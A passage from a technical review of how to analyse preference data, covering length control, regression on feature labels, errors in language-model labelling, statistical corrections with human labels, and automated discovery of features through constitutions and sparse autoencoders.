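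*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the idea to a benchmark where a language model, rather than a person, compares each response with one from a baseline model. It fits a regression to the judge's choices, then predicts what they would have been if the two responses had been equally long. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The result suggests the judge favored longer responses more than Arena voters did. It doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is free of length effects, because the Arena ranking wasn't controlled for style at the time.

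Adding length to a regression on feature labels changes the meaning of the other coefficients. The coefficient for "more informative" becomes the value of being more informative *in the same number of words*. That is the right quantity for checking whether raters reward padding. But if a good explanation needs an extra paragraph, the length coefficient may include some of the explanation's value. A control can also omit relevant factors. Arena's team acknowledges on its *sentiment control* page that positive sentiment might simply be correlated with better answers.

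Length control also helps when comparing judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a length-controlled win-rate change to compare people's choices with those of language models. The win-rate change for fulfilling a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing was about four points lower with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge than with people.

### Accounting for who wrote the response

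Two other studies use mixed-effects models, which add separate terms for groups such as conversations or the language models that wrote the responses. The fit estimates how much the groups vary and shrinks each group's term accordingly.

In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analysed 7,960 English conversations from PRISM. They predicted whether each response got the highest score among the two to four on offer, rather than comparing pairs. Their features came from Google's Perspective API, which estimated the probability that a response showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or toxicity. They found reasoning and nuance too collinear to separate, so they multiplied the two probabilities.

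Kyrychenko and colleagues used a normal prior with a standard deviation of a million, which has practically no effect. The coefficient for reasoning and nuance was 1.036, with a 95% credible interval from 0.888 to 1.185. This isn't comparable with the 0.24 from the 2023 study, because one unit here means going from a probability of 0 to 1. They write that a 10-percentage-point rise in that probability increases the odds of getting the top score by 18.18%, but they got this figure by dividing the effect of a full unit by ten. Effects on the odds multiply, so the correct figure is e^0.1036 − 1, or about 10.9%.

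The model also has no term for response length. Chen and colleagues found that length was strongly associated with PRISM ratings, and well-reasoned responses are probably longer, so length may explain some of this effect.

Toxicity had a positive coefficient of 0.729 for getting the top score, although more toxic responses had lower scores on average. The Bayes factor for a positive coefficient is 141.857, or 3,972 divided by 28, because 28 of the 4,000 posterior draws were negative. That is fairly strong evidence if the model is right, but the interval is wide, from 0.259 to 1.195. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that reducing scores to a single winner may lose important details.

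Which language model wrote the response also mattered a good deal. Adding terms for the models improved the expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a regression predicts new data, by 504.9 (standard error 30.5). The seven text measures therefore did not capture much of what distinguished one model's responses from another's.

Hou and colleagues asked whether researchers like citations in answers to scientific questions. Their larger dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. They measured both the number of citations and their diversity, which is higher when a response spreads its citations evenly over many sources. A response that cites one paper five times and three others once each has more citations than a response that cites each of the four papers once, but its citations are less diverse.

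With length and unique content held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in the diversity difference raised a response's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. Because responses with more citations often cite more sources, calculating a win rate for each feature separately could have hidden both effects.

The effect of length varied much more. It was −1.2 points in SciArena (not statistically significant) but 21.4 points in ResearchQA, a second dataset with only 169 comparisons. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in the raters, the collection methods and the responses compared may explain the gap. All the ResearchQA comparisons were between the same two language models, so if one usually wrote longer responses, its other advantages could be mistaken for an effect of length.

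They also tested for an interaction, that is, whether the effect of citation diversity depends on length. Of the ten models, which covered people and four language-model judges on both datasets, only one showed a significant interaction, and it was for a language-model judge. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, so this is little evidence of an interaction.

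But the test may have been unable to detect an interaction between length and diversity. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of every feature difference and should also change the sign of the log-odds, but the product of two differences stays the same. If Hou and colleagues multiplied the length difference by the diversity difference, the usual way to add an interaction to a model like theirs, random ordering of the responses would push the product's coefficient towards zero no matter how strongly the features interacted.

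To avoid this, an analyst can multiply one difference by a quantity that doesn't depend on the order of the responses, such as their average length. The same approach works for a feature whose effect depends on the prompt. For example, multiplying the "more concise" label by 1 for yes-or-no questions and 0 otherwise lets brevity help in the first case and hurt in the second.

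## How accurate are feature labels produced by a language model?

The regression treats every feature label as correct, so the labelling model's mistakes affect the coefficients. The number of mistakes depends partly on how researchers ask the model for labels.

### Comparing two responses or scoring each one

Sharma and colleagues asked a language model to compare the two responses, while Go and colleagues asked one to score each response. Scores can show how large a difference is, but language models tend to give the same few numbers.

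*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tests both methods on political texts that crowdworkers had already compared in pairs. The crowdworkers had judged which survey answers about immigration expressed more fear, which campaign advertisements were more negative, and which statements in congressional hearings were more like grandstanding. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. In preference data, this bunching would create false ties, because two responses that both score 8 have a difference of zero even if one clearly has more of the feature.

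Plain scores did worse than comparisons, but scores did at least as well when the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Suppose a model gives one response an 80% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 7, and gives the other an 80% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 9. Both plain scores are 8, but the averages are 7.8 and 8.2.

With five examples in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B's averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with people's ranking of the advertisements, while a ranking built from its comparisons had a correlation of 0.87. For grandstanding in statements, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.56. But the two methods matched the crowdworkers' choices equally often, in 81% of pairs of advertisements and 67% of pairs of statements. A feature label only records which response has more of the feature, so the methods look about equally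 good for labeling.

Some of the mistakes counted against the models in the 67% accuracy figure may be the crowdworkers'. Licht and colleagues took immigration answers that the models and the crowdworkers had ranked very differently, and had four people, including two of the study's authors, compare them again. In the vast majority of cases, the new judgments fitted the model rankings better than the crowdworkers' rankings.

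Averaged scores also require the model's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold, and they barely help when the model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as Llama-3.3-70B usually did. Scoring texts normally takes fewer queries than comparing them, since 1,000 texts need only 1,000 scores but form about 500,000 pairs. But preference data already comes in pairs, so each feature requires two scores per pair but only one comparison.

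*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) also uses comparisons, with "negligible" as a third verdict. This consistently gave better ratings than asking for a value for each option.

### Asking in both orders

A labelling model may favour whichever response comes first or second in its prompt. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore asked every question twice, with the responses swapped, and kept a label only if the model picked the same response both times. They had 21 language models judge 87 features in 50,013 pairs from 17 sources, including 4,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, which took 182.7 million calls. The two smallest models picked whichever response came second about 80% of the time, so the researchers left them out of the main results.

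Swapping the order of the responses removes some errors better than others. If a model always picks the second response, its verdict always reverses and the label is discarded. If it guesses at random, its two guesses will agree half the time by chance, and those labels are kept. Swapping never removes a mistake that doesn't depend on the order, such as treating a false claim as true. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar limit when language models scored student essays. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate.

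Position bias distorts results most when an analyst always puts the rater's preferred response first. A model that picks the second response 80% of the time would make a feature with no effect appear to lose 80% of its comparisons. Shuffling the responses brings this back to 50%, although the bias still adds random error. Sharma and colleagues don't describe a second pass with the responses in reverse order.

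Cao and colleagues also asked each model which response was better overall, and found that models agreed more about features than about which response was better. For one pair of home-workout plans, 8 models chose the first and 11 chose the second. But all 19 rated the second as more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight rated the first as more insightful.

| Who judged, and which feature labels count | Agreement on the better response | Agreement on features |
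|---|---|---|
| 19 models, labels that survive the swap | 77.1% | 90.7% |
| 19 models, labels from one order only | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| 7 people, 23 selected pairs | 62.1% | 92.3% |

The models agree more on features than on overall preference only because inconsistent feature labels were discarded. The researchers asked for the overall preference with the responses in only one order, so they could not filter those answers the same way. When two models preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of feature labels, but only 22% of the possible comparisons had a consistent label from both models. With labels from one order, agreement was 69.5%. If "no usable label" counts as an answer, agreement beyond chance is lower for features than for overall preference (0.43 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect).

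The result for people comes from a small study. Cao and colleagues picked 23 pairs, 21 of them because the models disagreed, and asked about only two or three features of each. People gave their overall preference first, which may have influenced their answers about the features.

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't prove that their labels were right, because models can share a mistake. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only the surface form of two responses, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets of judgements. Two labelling models that relied on the same surface cues would often agree, regardless of the responses' content. So the similar results that Sharma and colleagues got with Claude 2 and GPT-4 are only mildly reassuring.

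Labels from different models aren't interchangeable either. Cao and colleagues fitted a regression to predict each model's overall preferences from its own feature labels, and it was right 82.2% of the time. When they substituted another model's labels and kept the coefficients, accuracy fell to 73.9%. Refitting the coefficients would probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

### General impressions, vague questions and missing knowledge

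People who think well of something overall tend to rate its separate qualities too highly. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces its original definition to Edward Thorndike in 1920. If a labelling model does the same, it may give a generally good response a +1 for being friendly, concise and rigorous, whether or not the response has those qualities.

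Asking about one feature at a time should reduce the halo effect. Sunkavalli found that scoring each aspect of an essay in a separate call halved it, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for the same reason. Sharma and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both asked about features separately. However, the model reads the same two responses each time, so a general impression can still affect every answer. Irrelevant information can also create such an impression. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding a sentence saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted language models' assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

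The JudgeProfile results may show a halo effect, in which each model judged its preferred response to be more accurate because it preferred it. Across all pairs of responses, the 19 models agreed on 85.2% of labels for factual accuracy, but this dropped to 64.3% when two models preferred different responses. Agreement on verbosity barely changed, from 96.5% to 96.2%. However, the models may instead have disagreed about the facts and preferred different responses as a result, and the agreement figures are consistent with both explanations.

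Vague questions cause a different kind of error. "Concise" can mean short or free of wasted words, and a long answer to a hard question might be concise in the second sense. The models agreed on only 82.5% of labels for conciseness. Sycophancy was hard to label. Two models both gave a consistent label in only 5% of cases, and they agreed on 86% of those.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the wording of a scoring criterion predicts a language model's verdict better than chance, even without the response. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing such criteria, includes a test that measures how much the wording matters by comparing scores before and after paraphrasing. Running this test on the 24 questions from 2023 would take little compute and would show which coefficients depend on the wording.

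Some features can't be judged from the text alone. To label truthfulness in the 2023 study, GPT-4 had to decide which response was "objectively correct", but its prompt included no search results or reference answer. Sharma and colleagues did supply the correct answer when they had GPT-4 grade quiz answers elsewhere in the same study. Without a reference answer, the truthfulness label records which response GPT-4 judged correct, and the errors will be concentrated on claims that sound right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' split between valid and invalid claims has the same weakness, because a language model made it.

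Small edits to a response can test whether a label tracks the quality it is meant to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must change its verdict when an edit changes that quality and keep it when an edit leaves that quality alone. For truthfulness, a researcher could change one date in a response and see whether the label flips. They could then restore the date, rewrite the response in a more confident tone, and see whether the label stays the same.

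### Should the labelling model know which response won?

The 2023 prompt didn't reveal the rater's choice, but Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) did reveal it in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. They showed a language model such as GPT-4o each prompt with its preferred and rejected responses, and asked it to infer the likely reasons for the choice. The model had to select one option in each of five categories. For style, the options were clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency, so it couldn't answer that style made no difference.

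This encourages rationalisation, because the model can produce a sensible-sounding explanation whichever response won. For example, it can attribute a shorter response's win to conciseness or a longer one's to vividness, and it could do so just as easily if the rater had chosen at random.

Suppose a feature has no effect on raters, and the labelling model lets the known choice decide its label in 20% of pairs. The feature wins all of those and half of the rest, so its apparent win rate is

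0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 50% = 60%

Held-out accuracy wouldn't expose the problem, because the labels on the held-out pairs would also contain the answer.

This may not matter much for Kim and colleagues, who instead used the inferred features to write varied instructions for training an assistant, so that it wouldn't drift towards a few popular styles. Their 10,000 starting pairs came from UltraFeedback, which Cao and colleagues list as a dataset of AI preferences, so GPT-4o was mostly explaining another model's choices.

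Wojtowicz and colleagues asked for reasons in a way that avoids this circularity. They had a language model give an equal number of reasons for choosing each option, and used these reasons only to decide which features to measure. The model then compared the options on each feature in a separate step.

Analysts should remove from the prompt both the rater's choice and the names of the models that wrote the responses, since either could influence the language model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten language models scored research proposals that carried labels saying who had written them. These authorship labels raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility.

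### What labelling errors do to the results

Sharma and colleagues' argument that labelling errors matter little in a large dataset holds for some errors and some conclusions.

Suppose the response with more of a feature truly wins 60% of the time, and the labelling model randomly gets 15% of the labels backwards. The observed win rate is

0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 57%

The feature's advantage over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 7. In a regression with only this feature, the coefficient would fall from 0.41 to 0.28.

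More data doesn't correct the estimate. With 15,000 pairs, the 95% margin of error around 57% is about ±0.8 points, which already excludes the true value of 60%. With 1.5 million pairs, the margin would shrink to ±0.08 points, but the estimate would still be 57%.

Random errors can also change the ranking of features. In a hypothetical case, the more truthful response wins 60% of the time but the model gets a quarter of the truthfulness labels wrong, while the response that better matches the user's beliefs wins 57% of the time and the model gets only one in twenty of those labels wrong. The observed win rates would be 55% for truthfulness and 56.3% for belief-matching, so belief-matching would rank higher. Truthfulness is probably harder to label than agreement in practice, too.

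Rare features are especially vulnerable to labels that report a difference where none exists. Suppose two responses truly differ on a feature in 10% of pairs, and the response with more of it is preferred in 60% of those. If the labelling model also assigns a random +1 or −1 to a tenth of the remaining pairs, nearly half of the nonzero labels will be meaningless, and the observed win rate will be about 55%.

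For a single feature, purely random errors can't reverse the direction of an effect unless more than half the labels are wrong. A large dataset also helps detect an effect that errors have shrunk. So the 2023 claim holds fairly well for whether an effect exists, but not for how large it is or which feature has the largest effect.

Errors that go along with quality are more dangerous because they can create an effect from nothing. Take a feature that raters ignore completely. In 70% of pairs, the labelling model judges it correctly, and the feature wins half of them. In the other 30%, the model can't tell, so it picks whichever response seems better overall, and raters prefer that response 70% of the time. The observed win rate is

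0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 70% = 56%

This false effect is as large as the top effect in the 2023 study. The top effect may still be real, because the regression also included features such as "relevant" and "well written", which would control for some of the general impression. They would control for all of it only if they measured overall quality perfectly. A larger dataset would make the false effect look more certain.

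### Correcting the estimates with a few human labels

A manual check like the one in the 2023 study can be used to estimate the error rate and correct the results if the sample is random and its findings are recorded. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that consistency statistics can't provide an estimate of the error rate without correct labels for comparison.

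Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference for this purpose in 2023. The basic calculation is

corrected estimate = model-label estimate on all pairs + (human-label estimate − model-label estimate) on the checked pairs

Suppose GPT-4's labels give a feature a win rate of 57% across 15,000 pairs. People then label a random sample of 500 of those pairs. On these 500, the win rate is 61% with the human labels and 58% with GPT-4's. The corrected estimate is 57 + (61 − 58) = 60%.

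The correction doesn't require the model's errors to be random. If the labelling model favours good responses, the difference on the checked pairs will, on average, equal that bias. But a small sample makes the result less precise. If 15% of GPT-4's labels are backwards, the margin of error is about ±3.4 points, compared with ±4.3 for the 500 human labels alone. GPT-4's labels add about as much precision as 300 more human labels.

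Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues published in the same year, applies a similar correction to individual items. If each pair has a 1 in 30 chance of being checked by a human, the correction for each checked pair is the human label minus the model label, multiplied by 30. The analyst can give a higher chance to pairs where a rare feature seems to differ, as long as every pair's chance is known and above zero.

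Both methods originally dealt mainly with model-labelled outcomes, whereas feature labels are the inputs to a regression. The same subtraction works for coefficients in large samples. An analyst fits the regression to GPT-4's labels on all pairs, then fits it separately to the human labels and GPT-4's labels on the checked pairs. The analyst subtracts the second GPT-4 coefficients from the human ones and adds the difference to the coefficients from all pairs. Checking 24 features in 500 pairs would take 12,000 human judgements, or about 3% of the number GPT-4 made for the 2023 study.

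In Sunkavalli's essay study, some language models marked far more harshly than others, and recalibrating them with 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that recalibration can fix. This suggests that even smaller samples can be useful, but they help less with comparisons, where a harsh model marks down both responses and the error mostly cancels out. The human scores didn't fix disagreements specific to each model, which are the errors that still matter for feature labels.

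The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. People can check conciseness by reading the response, but they need sources to check truthfulness. In a separate experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that corrected a misconception and one that defended it persuasively. They tended to prefer the corrective response, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, which were the ones Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. Although the workers were choosing the response they preferred rather than labelling truthfulness, the result suggests that people without sources may make many of the same mistakes as the labelling model.

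## Can a language model find the features itself?

Sharma and colleagues' list of 24 features didn't include refusals, so their regression couldn't show whether raters disliked refusals. Adding refusals by hand fixes this omission, but someone has to think of it first. Several newer methods instead have a language model read the pairs and write the list of features.

### From choices to principles

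An early method reverses Constitutional AI, in which people write a constitution and a language model uses it to choose between responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the choices and look for the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Here p_o stands for the raters' choices and p_M(c) for the choices that language model M makes when its prompt contains c. Agreement is the share of pairs where the two match. Nobody can try every possible list, so the method approximates the best one in five steps:

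1. **Propose.** A language model sees one pair and the rater's choice, and suggests short rules that might explain it. One of the two prompts asks for rules that select *bad* responses, so that the candidates include undesirable traits.
2. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups rules whose numbers are close.
3. **Deduplicate.** The method keeps one random rule from each cluster.
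4. **Test.** A language model reads each pair without seeing the rater's choice. For each rule, it votes for the first response or the second, or marks the rule as not relevant. These votes are feature labels in all but name.
5. **Filter.** The method drops rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top few, usually five.

A language model then receives the finished list and tries to reconstruct the choices.

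In step 1, the model knows which response won, so it may invent a reason to justify that choice. Step 4 limits this problem by testing whether the reason predicts choices that the model can't see.

Findeis and colleagues first built simple rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, into 30 artificial pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo reconstructed 87% of the choices with the list of rules discovered from them and 38% without it, although the list was tested on the same pairs it came from.

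A test on human choices used 130 pairs from the AlpacaEval benchmark, 65 for discovery and 65 held out. GPT-4o matched 68.5% of the choices with a list of discovered features and 72.6% without one. The model's preferences were already similar to these raters', so the list added little and may have interfered with its judgments.

They then reversed every label. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66.4% of the time when given a list of principles discovered from the reversed data, and 26.9% of the time without one. When they skipped the testing and filtering steps, agreement with a list dropped to 40.8%. GPT-4o can evidently find and follow preferences opposed to its own, but the experiment is weak evidence that the individual principles were right. Reversing GPT-4o's usual verdicts would have scored 72.3%, so a list that conveyed only "pick the worse response" could have done just as well.

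The votes on single principles are more useful for an audit. Findeis and colleagues tested some suspicious principles on about 13,000 pairs. Where the principle applied, the response with a numbered list won 73% of the time in AlpacaEval, 72% in PRISM and 62% in Chatbot Arena. Responses that put neutrality ahead of information won 58% of the time in PRISM but 41% in Chatbot Arena. These are raw win rates, so responses with numbered lists may have won partly because they were longer or more thorough. Findeis and colleagues suggest weighting the principles with a regression, as Go and colleagues did with their 13 features.

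### Why a list isn't a decision rule

Suppose a constitution contains two principles: select the response that is more concise, and select the response that gives an example. A user asks what "ephemeral" means. Response A is "Lasting a very short time." Response B adds "Morning dew is ephemeral." The principles now disagree, and nothing in the list settles the matter:

| How to apply the list | Result |
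|---|---|
| Majority vote | A tie, one vote each |
| Priority vote | Follows whichever principle was more accurate on past choices |
| Language-model judge | Depends on the model's own judgement |
| Regression with coefficients of 0.2 (concise) and 0.5 (example) | B wins with probability σ(0.5 − 0.2) ≈ 57% |

If we add a third principle, "select the response with fewer words", which is nearly the same as the first, A now wins the majority vote by two to one. A regression would divide the 0.2 between the two similar principles, so B's chance would stay at 57%.

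The regression's results depend on the assumption that the features' effects add up. If accuracy has a weight of 1.0 and five pleasant qualities have weights of 0.25 each, the regression predicts that raters will prefer an inaccurate response with all five to an accurate one with none 56% of the time. It can describe a rater who never accepts an inaccurate answer only if accuracy outweighs all the other features combined. It also can't represent a condition such as "unless the user asked for detail" without an interaction term.

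### How much does the rule matter?

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three roles. A *discoverer* proposes principles, an *annotator* (a labelling model) votes on each pair under each principle, and an *executor* makes the final choice. The executor can be either a language model that reads the principles or a formula that combines the votes.

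They tried six language models on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, which makes 18 combinations. Each had 520 or 800 pairs for building a list of 30 principles and 128 or 400 for testing it. They also tested a refined way of discovering principles, described below. The average held-out accuracies were:

| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
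| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the judge beat majority vote in 17 of the 18 combinations and tied in the other. The two methods used the same list of principles but picked the same response in only 73.4% of pairs, so more than a quarter of the reconstructed choices depended on how the list was applied.

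Clifford and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the list leaves out, but there are also more mundane causes. Their majority vote picks response A in a tie, and narrow principles probably produce many ties. If a fifth of the pairs were tied, this rule alone would make the two executors disagree on about 10% of pairs.

Overfitting also hurts majority vote. Clifford and colleagues built each list by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved majority vote on the training pairs, where majority vote reached 69.5%. For AlpacaEval with DeepSeek v3.1, half of the 30 chosen principles each applied to about two or fewer of the 520 training pairs. With this selection method, the judge beat majority vote by 3.0 points on held-out data. The lead was 1.4 points when the researchers instead ranked principles individually, as Findeis and colleagues had.

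The judge can also use its own preferences when the list doesn't help. On PRISM, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini produced very different lists. GPT-4o-mini's included avoiding any mention of "previous recipe failures" and giving advice on managing cash flow. As judges, the two models were about equally accurate with their own lists (65.7% and 66.0%), and Clifford and colleagues conclude that very different constitutions can explain the same data. But majority vote scored 65.2% with DeepSeek's list and only 60.8% with GPT-4o-mini's. It seems likely that GPT-4o-mini's list was worse and that the model made up the difference when it acted as judge.

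The comparison of executors doesn't include a judge with no list, so it can't show how much the principles contribute. The contribution could be small, since GPT-4o did slightly better without a list in the 2024 study.

The comparison also lacks a logistic regression with fitted coefficients, although majority vote amounts to one with equal coefficients. Boosted trees can learn exceptions and interactions, yet they did about as well as majority vote. This is mild evidence that adding up the votes loses little, but 800 pairs may be too few to learn many exceptions. A single tree is less suited to adding up votes. To reproduce a majority vote over an odd number d of principles, it needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 principles.

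### What better principles change

The refined method, ICAI+, tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs and discards it early if it rarely applies or is often wrong. If a principle is only moderately accurate, typically between 55% and 65%, the discoverer rewrites it using pairs where the principle succeeded and pairs where it failed. The new version often contains an exception, such as "except when the prompt requests brevity" in a principle about giving specifics.

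This mostly helped the transparent executors. Majority vote gained 3.9 points and the judge gained 1.0, while agreement between them rose to 78.4%. Nearly all of the judge's remaining lead comes from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model. Across the other five models, the two executors were equally accurate on average. A developer using one of those five could therefore replace an opaque judge with a simple vote count without losing accuracy.

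Selected principles also applied more often after refinement, to 51% of training pairs instead of 14%, averaged over the 18 combinations. Some apply broadly because they are close to an overall verdict. One is to select "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". That may predict choices well, but it doesn't specify what raters count as essential or excessive. Writing exceptions into a principle also leaves the trade-off to the labelling model's interpretation instead of the regression, where anyone can inspect it.

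### Do different models read a principle the same way?

Clifford and colleagues took ten original and ten refined principles from each discoverer and had all six models use them to vote on responses. When two models both marked a principle as applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time for original principles and 73.0% for refined ones, so refining the principles hardly improved agreement. When one model repeated the task, its votes matched its earlier ones 80.5% of the time.

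A model that contradicts itself in a fifth of cases can't agree very often with other models. GPT-5.4-nano also lowers the average considerably. Without it, models agree with each other about 75% of the time on the original principles. On the refined principles, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 81.4% of votes. The self-agreement figure is also an average, and stronger models may be more consistent than it suggests. The problem looks less severe for them. All six models were small or fairly old by mid-2026.

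The prompt may have made the votes less specific. It told the models to be decisive and, when uncertain, to choose the response that "fits better overall", which encourages a halo effect.

### Twenty-one reasons for everything?

A shorter list would be easier to use if it covered most of what people care about. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for such a list in 18,319 Chatbot Arena pairs. They told GPT-4o which response had won and asked for the likely stylistic reasons. This produced 4,469 distinct phrases, which GPT-4o merged into 230 groups. The researchers kept the 21 groups that appeared in at least 1% of pairs.

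GPT-4o cited clarity in 48% of pairs, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. According to the abstract, the 21 categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals", but this figure is the share of the phrases that fall into those categories. It measures how well the categories summarise GPT-4o's explanations, not how much of the variation in people's choices they predict.

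The method also has no equivalent of the 2024 testing step. GPT-4o explained why the winning response won, but nobody checked how often the losing response was clearer, so clarity could appear in half the explanations and still have a coefficient of zero.

Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people to explain the recorded choices by selecting from a set of reasons. The participants picked the reason GPT-4o had generated for that pair more than 70% of the time, and "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. Like GPT-4o, they were explaining someone else's choice after learning the result, so their answers show only that its reasons are plausible.

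Some of the categories capture real properties of the text. When the researchers trained small language models on the pairs in the "concise" category, the models' responses became 60% shorter. For about 40% of the categories, this kind of training significantly improved the intended quality.

### Describing differences before looking at the outcome

A discovery method doesn't have to explain the choice. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) have a language model compare two texts, list the features they differ on, and identify which text is stronger on each. Another call groups the descriptions into shared features. Each comparison then gets a +1, −1 or 0 for every feature, but here a 0 means that the model didn't mention that feature.

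Their statistical model gives each text a hidden score on each feature. If Δ is the gap between two texts' scores, then

P(model mentions the feature) = σ(ln(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

P(first text is stronger, if mentioned) = σ(Δ + β)

The term ln(2 cosh Δ) grows with the gap between the two texts' scores, whichever text scores higher. γ reflects how readily the model mentions the feature, and β corrects for a tendency to favour whichever text comes first. With γ = −2, the model would mention a feature 21% of the time when two texts score equally on it and 50% of the time when their scores differ by 2. The model's failure to mention a feature is therefore weak evidence that the texts are similar on it.

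Two checks on the fit also show which features' scores the data can determine. The condition number compares how precisely the data determine the best- and worst-estimated combinations of scores. It becomes very large if some texts have almost no informative comparisons linking them to the rest, because their scores could then shift relative to the others with little effect on the fit. Reliability is the share of the spread in scores that reflects real differences rather than estimation error. The method removes features that fail either check and refits the model.

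Arnaudo and colleagues tested this on 200 artificial cover letters with 16 planted features. Their method found all 16, while GPT-5.4 found 13 when it read all the letters at once. The full procedure cost $3.45, compared with $0.26 for asking GPT-5.4 directly.

They also applied the method to ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people mark replies that changed their minds. It found 29 features in 300 exchanges and kept 16 as reliable. Dropping the other 13 barely reduced accuracy. A regression on language-model scores for the 16 predicted the more persuasive reply in 62.1% of 800 held-out pairs, compared with 62.6% for all 29.

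The same study tested a list of 16 features that GPT-5.4 had written in advance from only a description of the task. These features overlapped so heavily that they measured roughly four independent qualities, while the 16 discovered features measured six to eight. Yet GPT-5.4's list predicted 61.3% of the choices, and reply length alone predicted 59.3%. Because the margins of error are more than three points either way, the study can't show that discovery improved prediction. The clearer benefit of discovery is that it gives an auditor a more varied set of features to examine.

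Nobody seems to have tried this method on raters' choices between AI responses. It would need adapting, because it depends on comparing each text with many others, and a response in a preference dataset is usually paired with only one other. A language model could compare responses to different prompts, as it did with replies to different Reddit posts, but "more concise" means little when one response defines a word and the other plans a holiday.

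## Can features be learned from the text without naming them first?

Movva and colleagues also describe how responses differ before considering which one raters preferred, but their method works with isolated pairs. A network finds ways in which the two responses tend to differ, and a language model then names them. The method can therefore identify refusals even if no one thought to look for them. The network never receives the raters' choices, so its features can't be after-the-fact explanations of those choices.

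### From two texts to 32 numbers

The method begins with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts. Texts with similar content get similar lists. Movva and colleagues use an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per text. They embed each response in a pair without its prompt and subtract the second list from the first, so most of what the responses have in common cancels out.

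The difference is still 1,536 numbers that nobody can read directly. A sparse autoencoder rewrites it as a sum of recurring patterns:

e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Here e(A) and e(B) are the two embeddings. Each d is a fixed list of 1,536 numbers that represents one way responses in this dataset differ. Each z, called an activation, is how strongly a particular pair differs in that way. Training adjusts each d so that the sum comes close to the actual difference between the embeddings even though most activations are zero. The autoencoder has 32 features, and on average 4 are active in a pair. That number can be higher for pairs that differ in many ways and lower for nearly identical ones.

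Suppose feature 5 corresponds to bulleted lists. An activation of 2 would mean that the first response is more list-like, −2 that the second is, and 0 that they don't noticeably differ. An activation is therefore much like a feature label that also indicates strength. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive activations. Movva and colleagues dropped that restriction because the network tended to learn every concept twice under it, once for each response.

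Setting the average number of active features per pair at 4 out of 32 makes the average feature active in 12.5% of pairs, whatever the dataset. The share of pairs in which a feature "occurs" therefore depends partly on this setting. With 8 active features per pair, the average share would double to 25%.

Thirty-two features is also very few, since autoencoders for studying the inside of language models often have tens of thousands. Movva and colleagues tried up to 128. On Community Alignment, this gave them 72 distinct features with reliable names instead of 24, but it didn't improve predictions across their seven datasets. An auditor looking for rare problems might still prefer the longer list.

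### What a name captures

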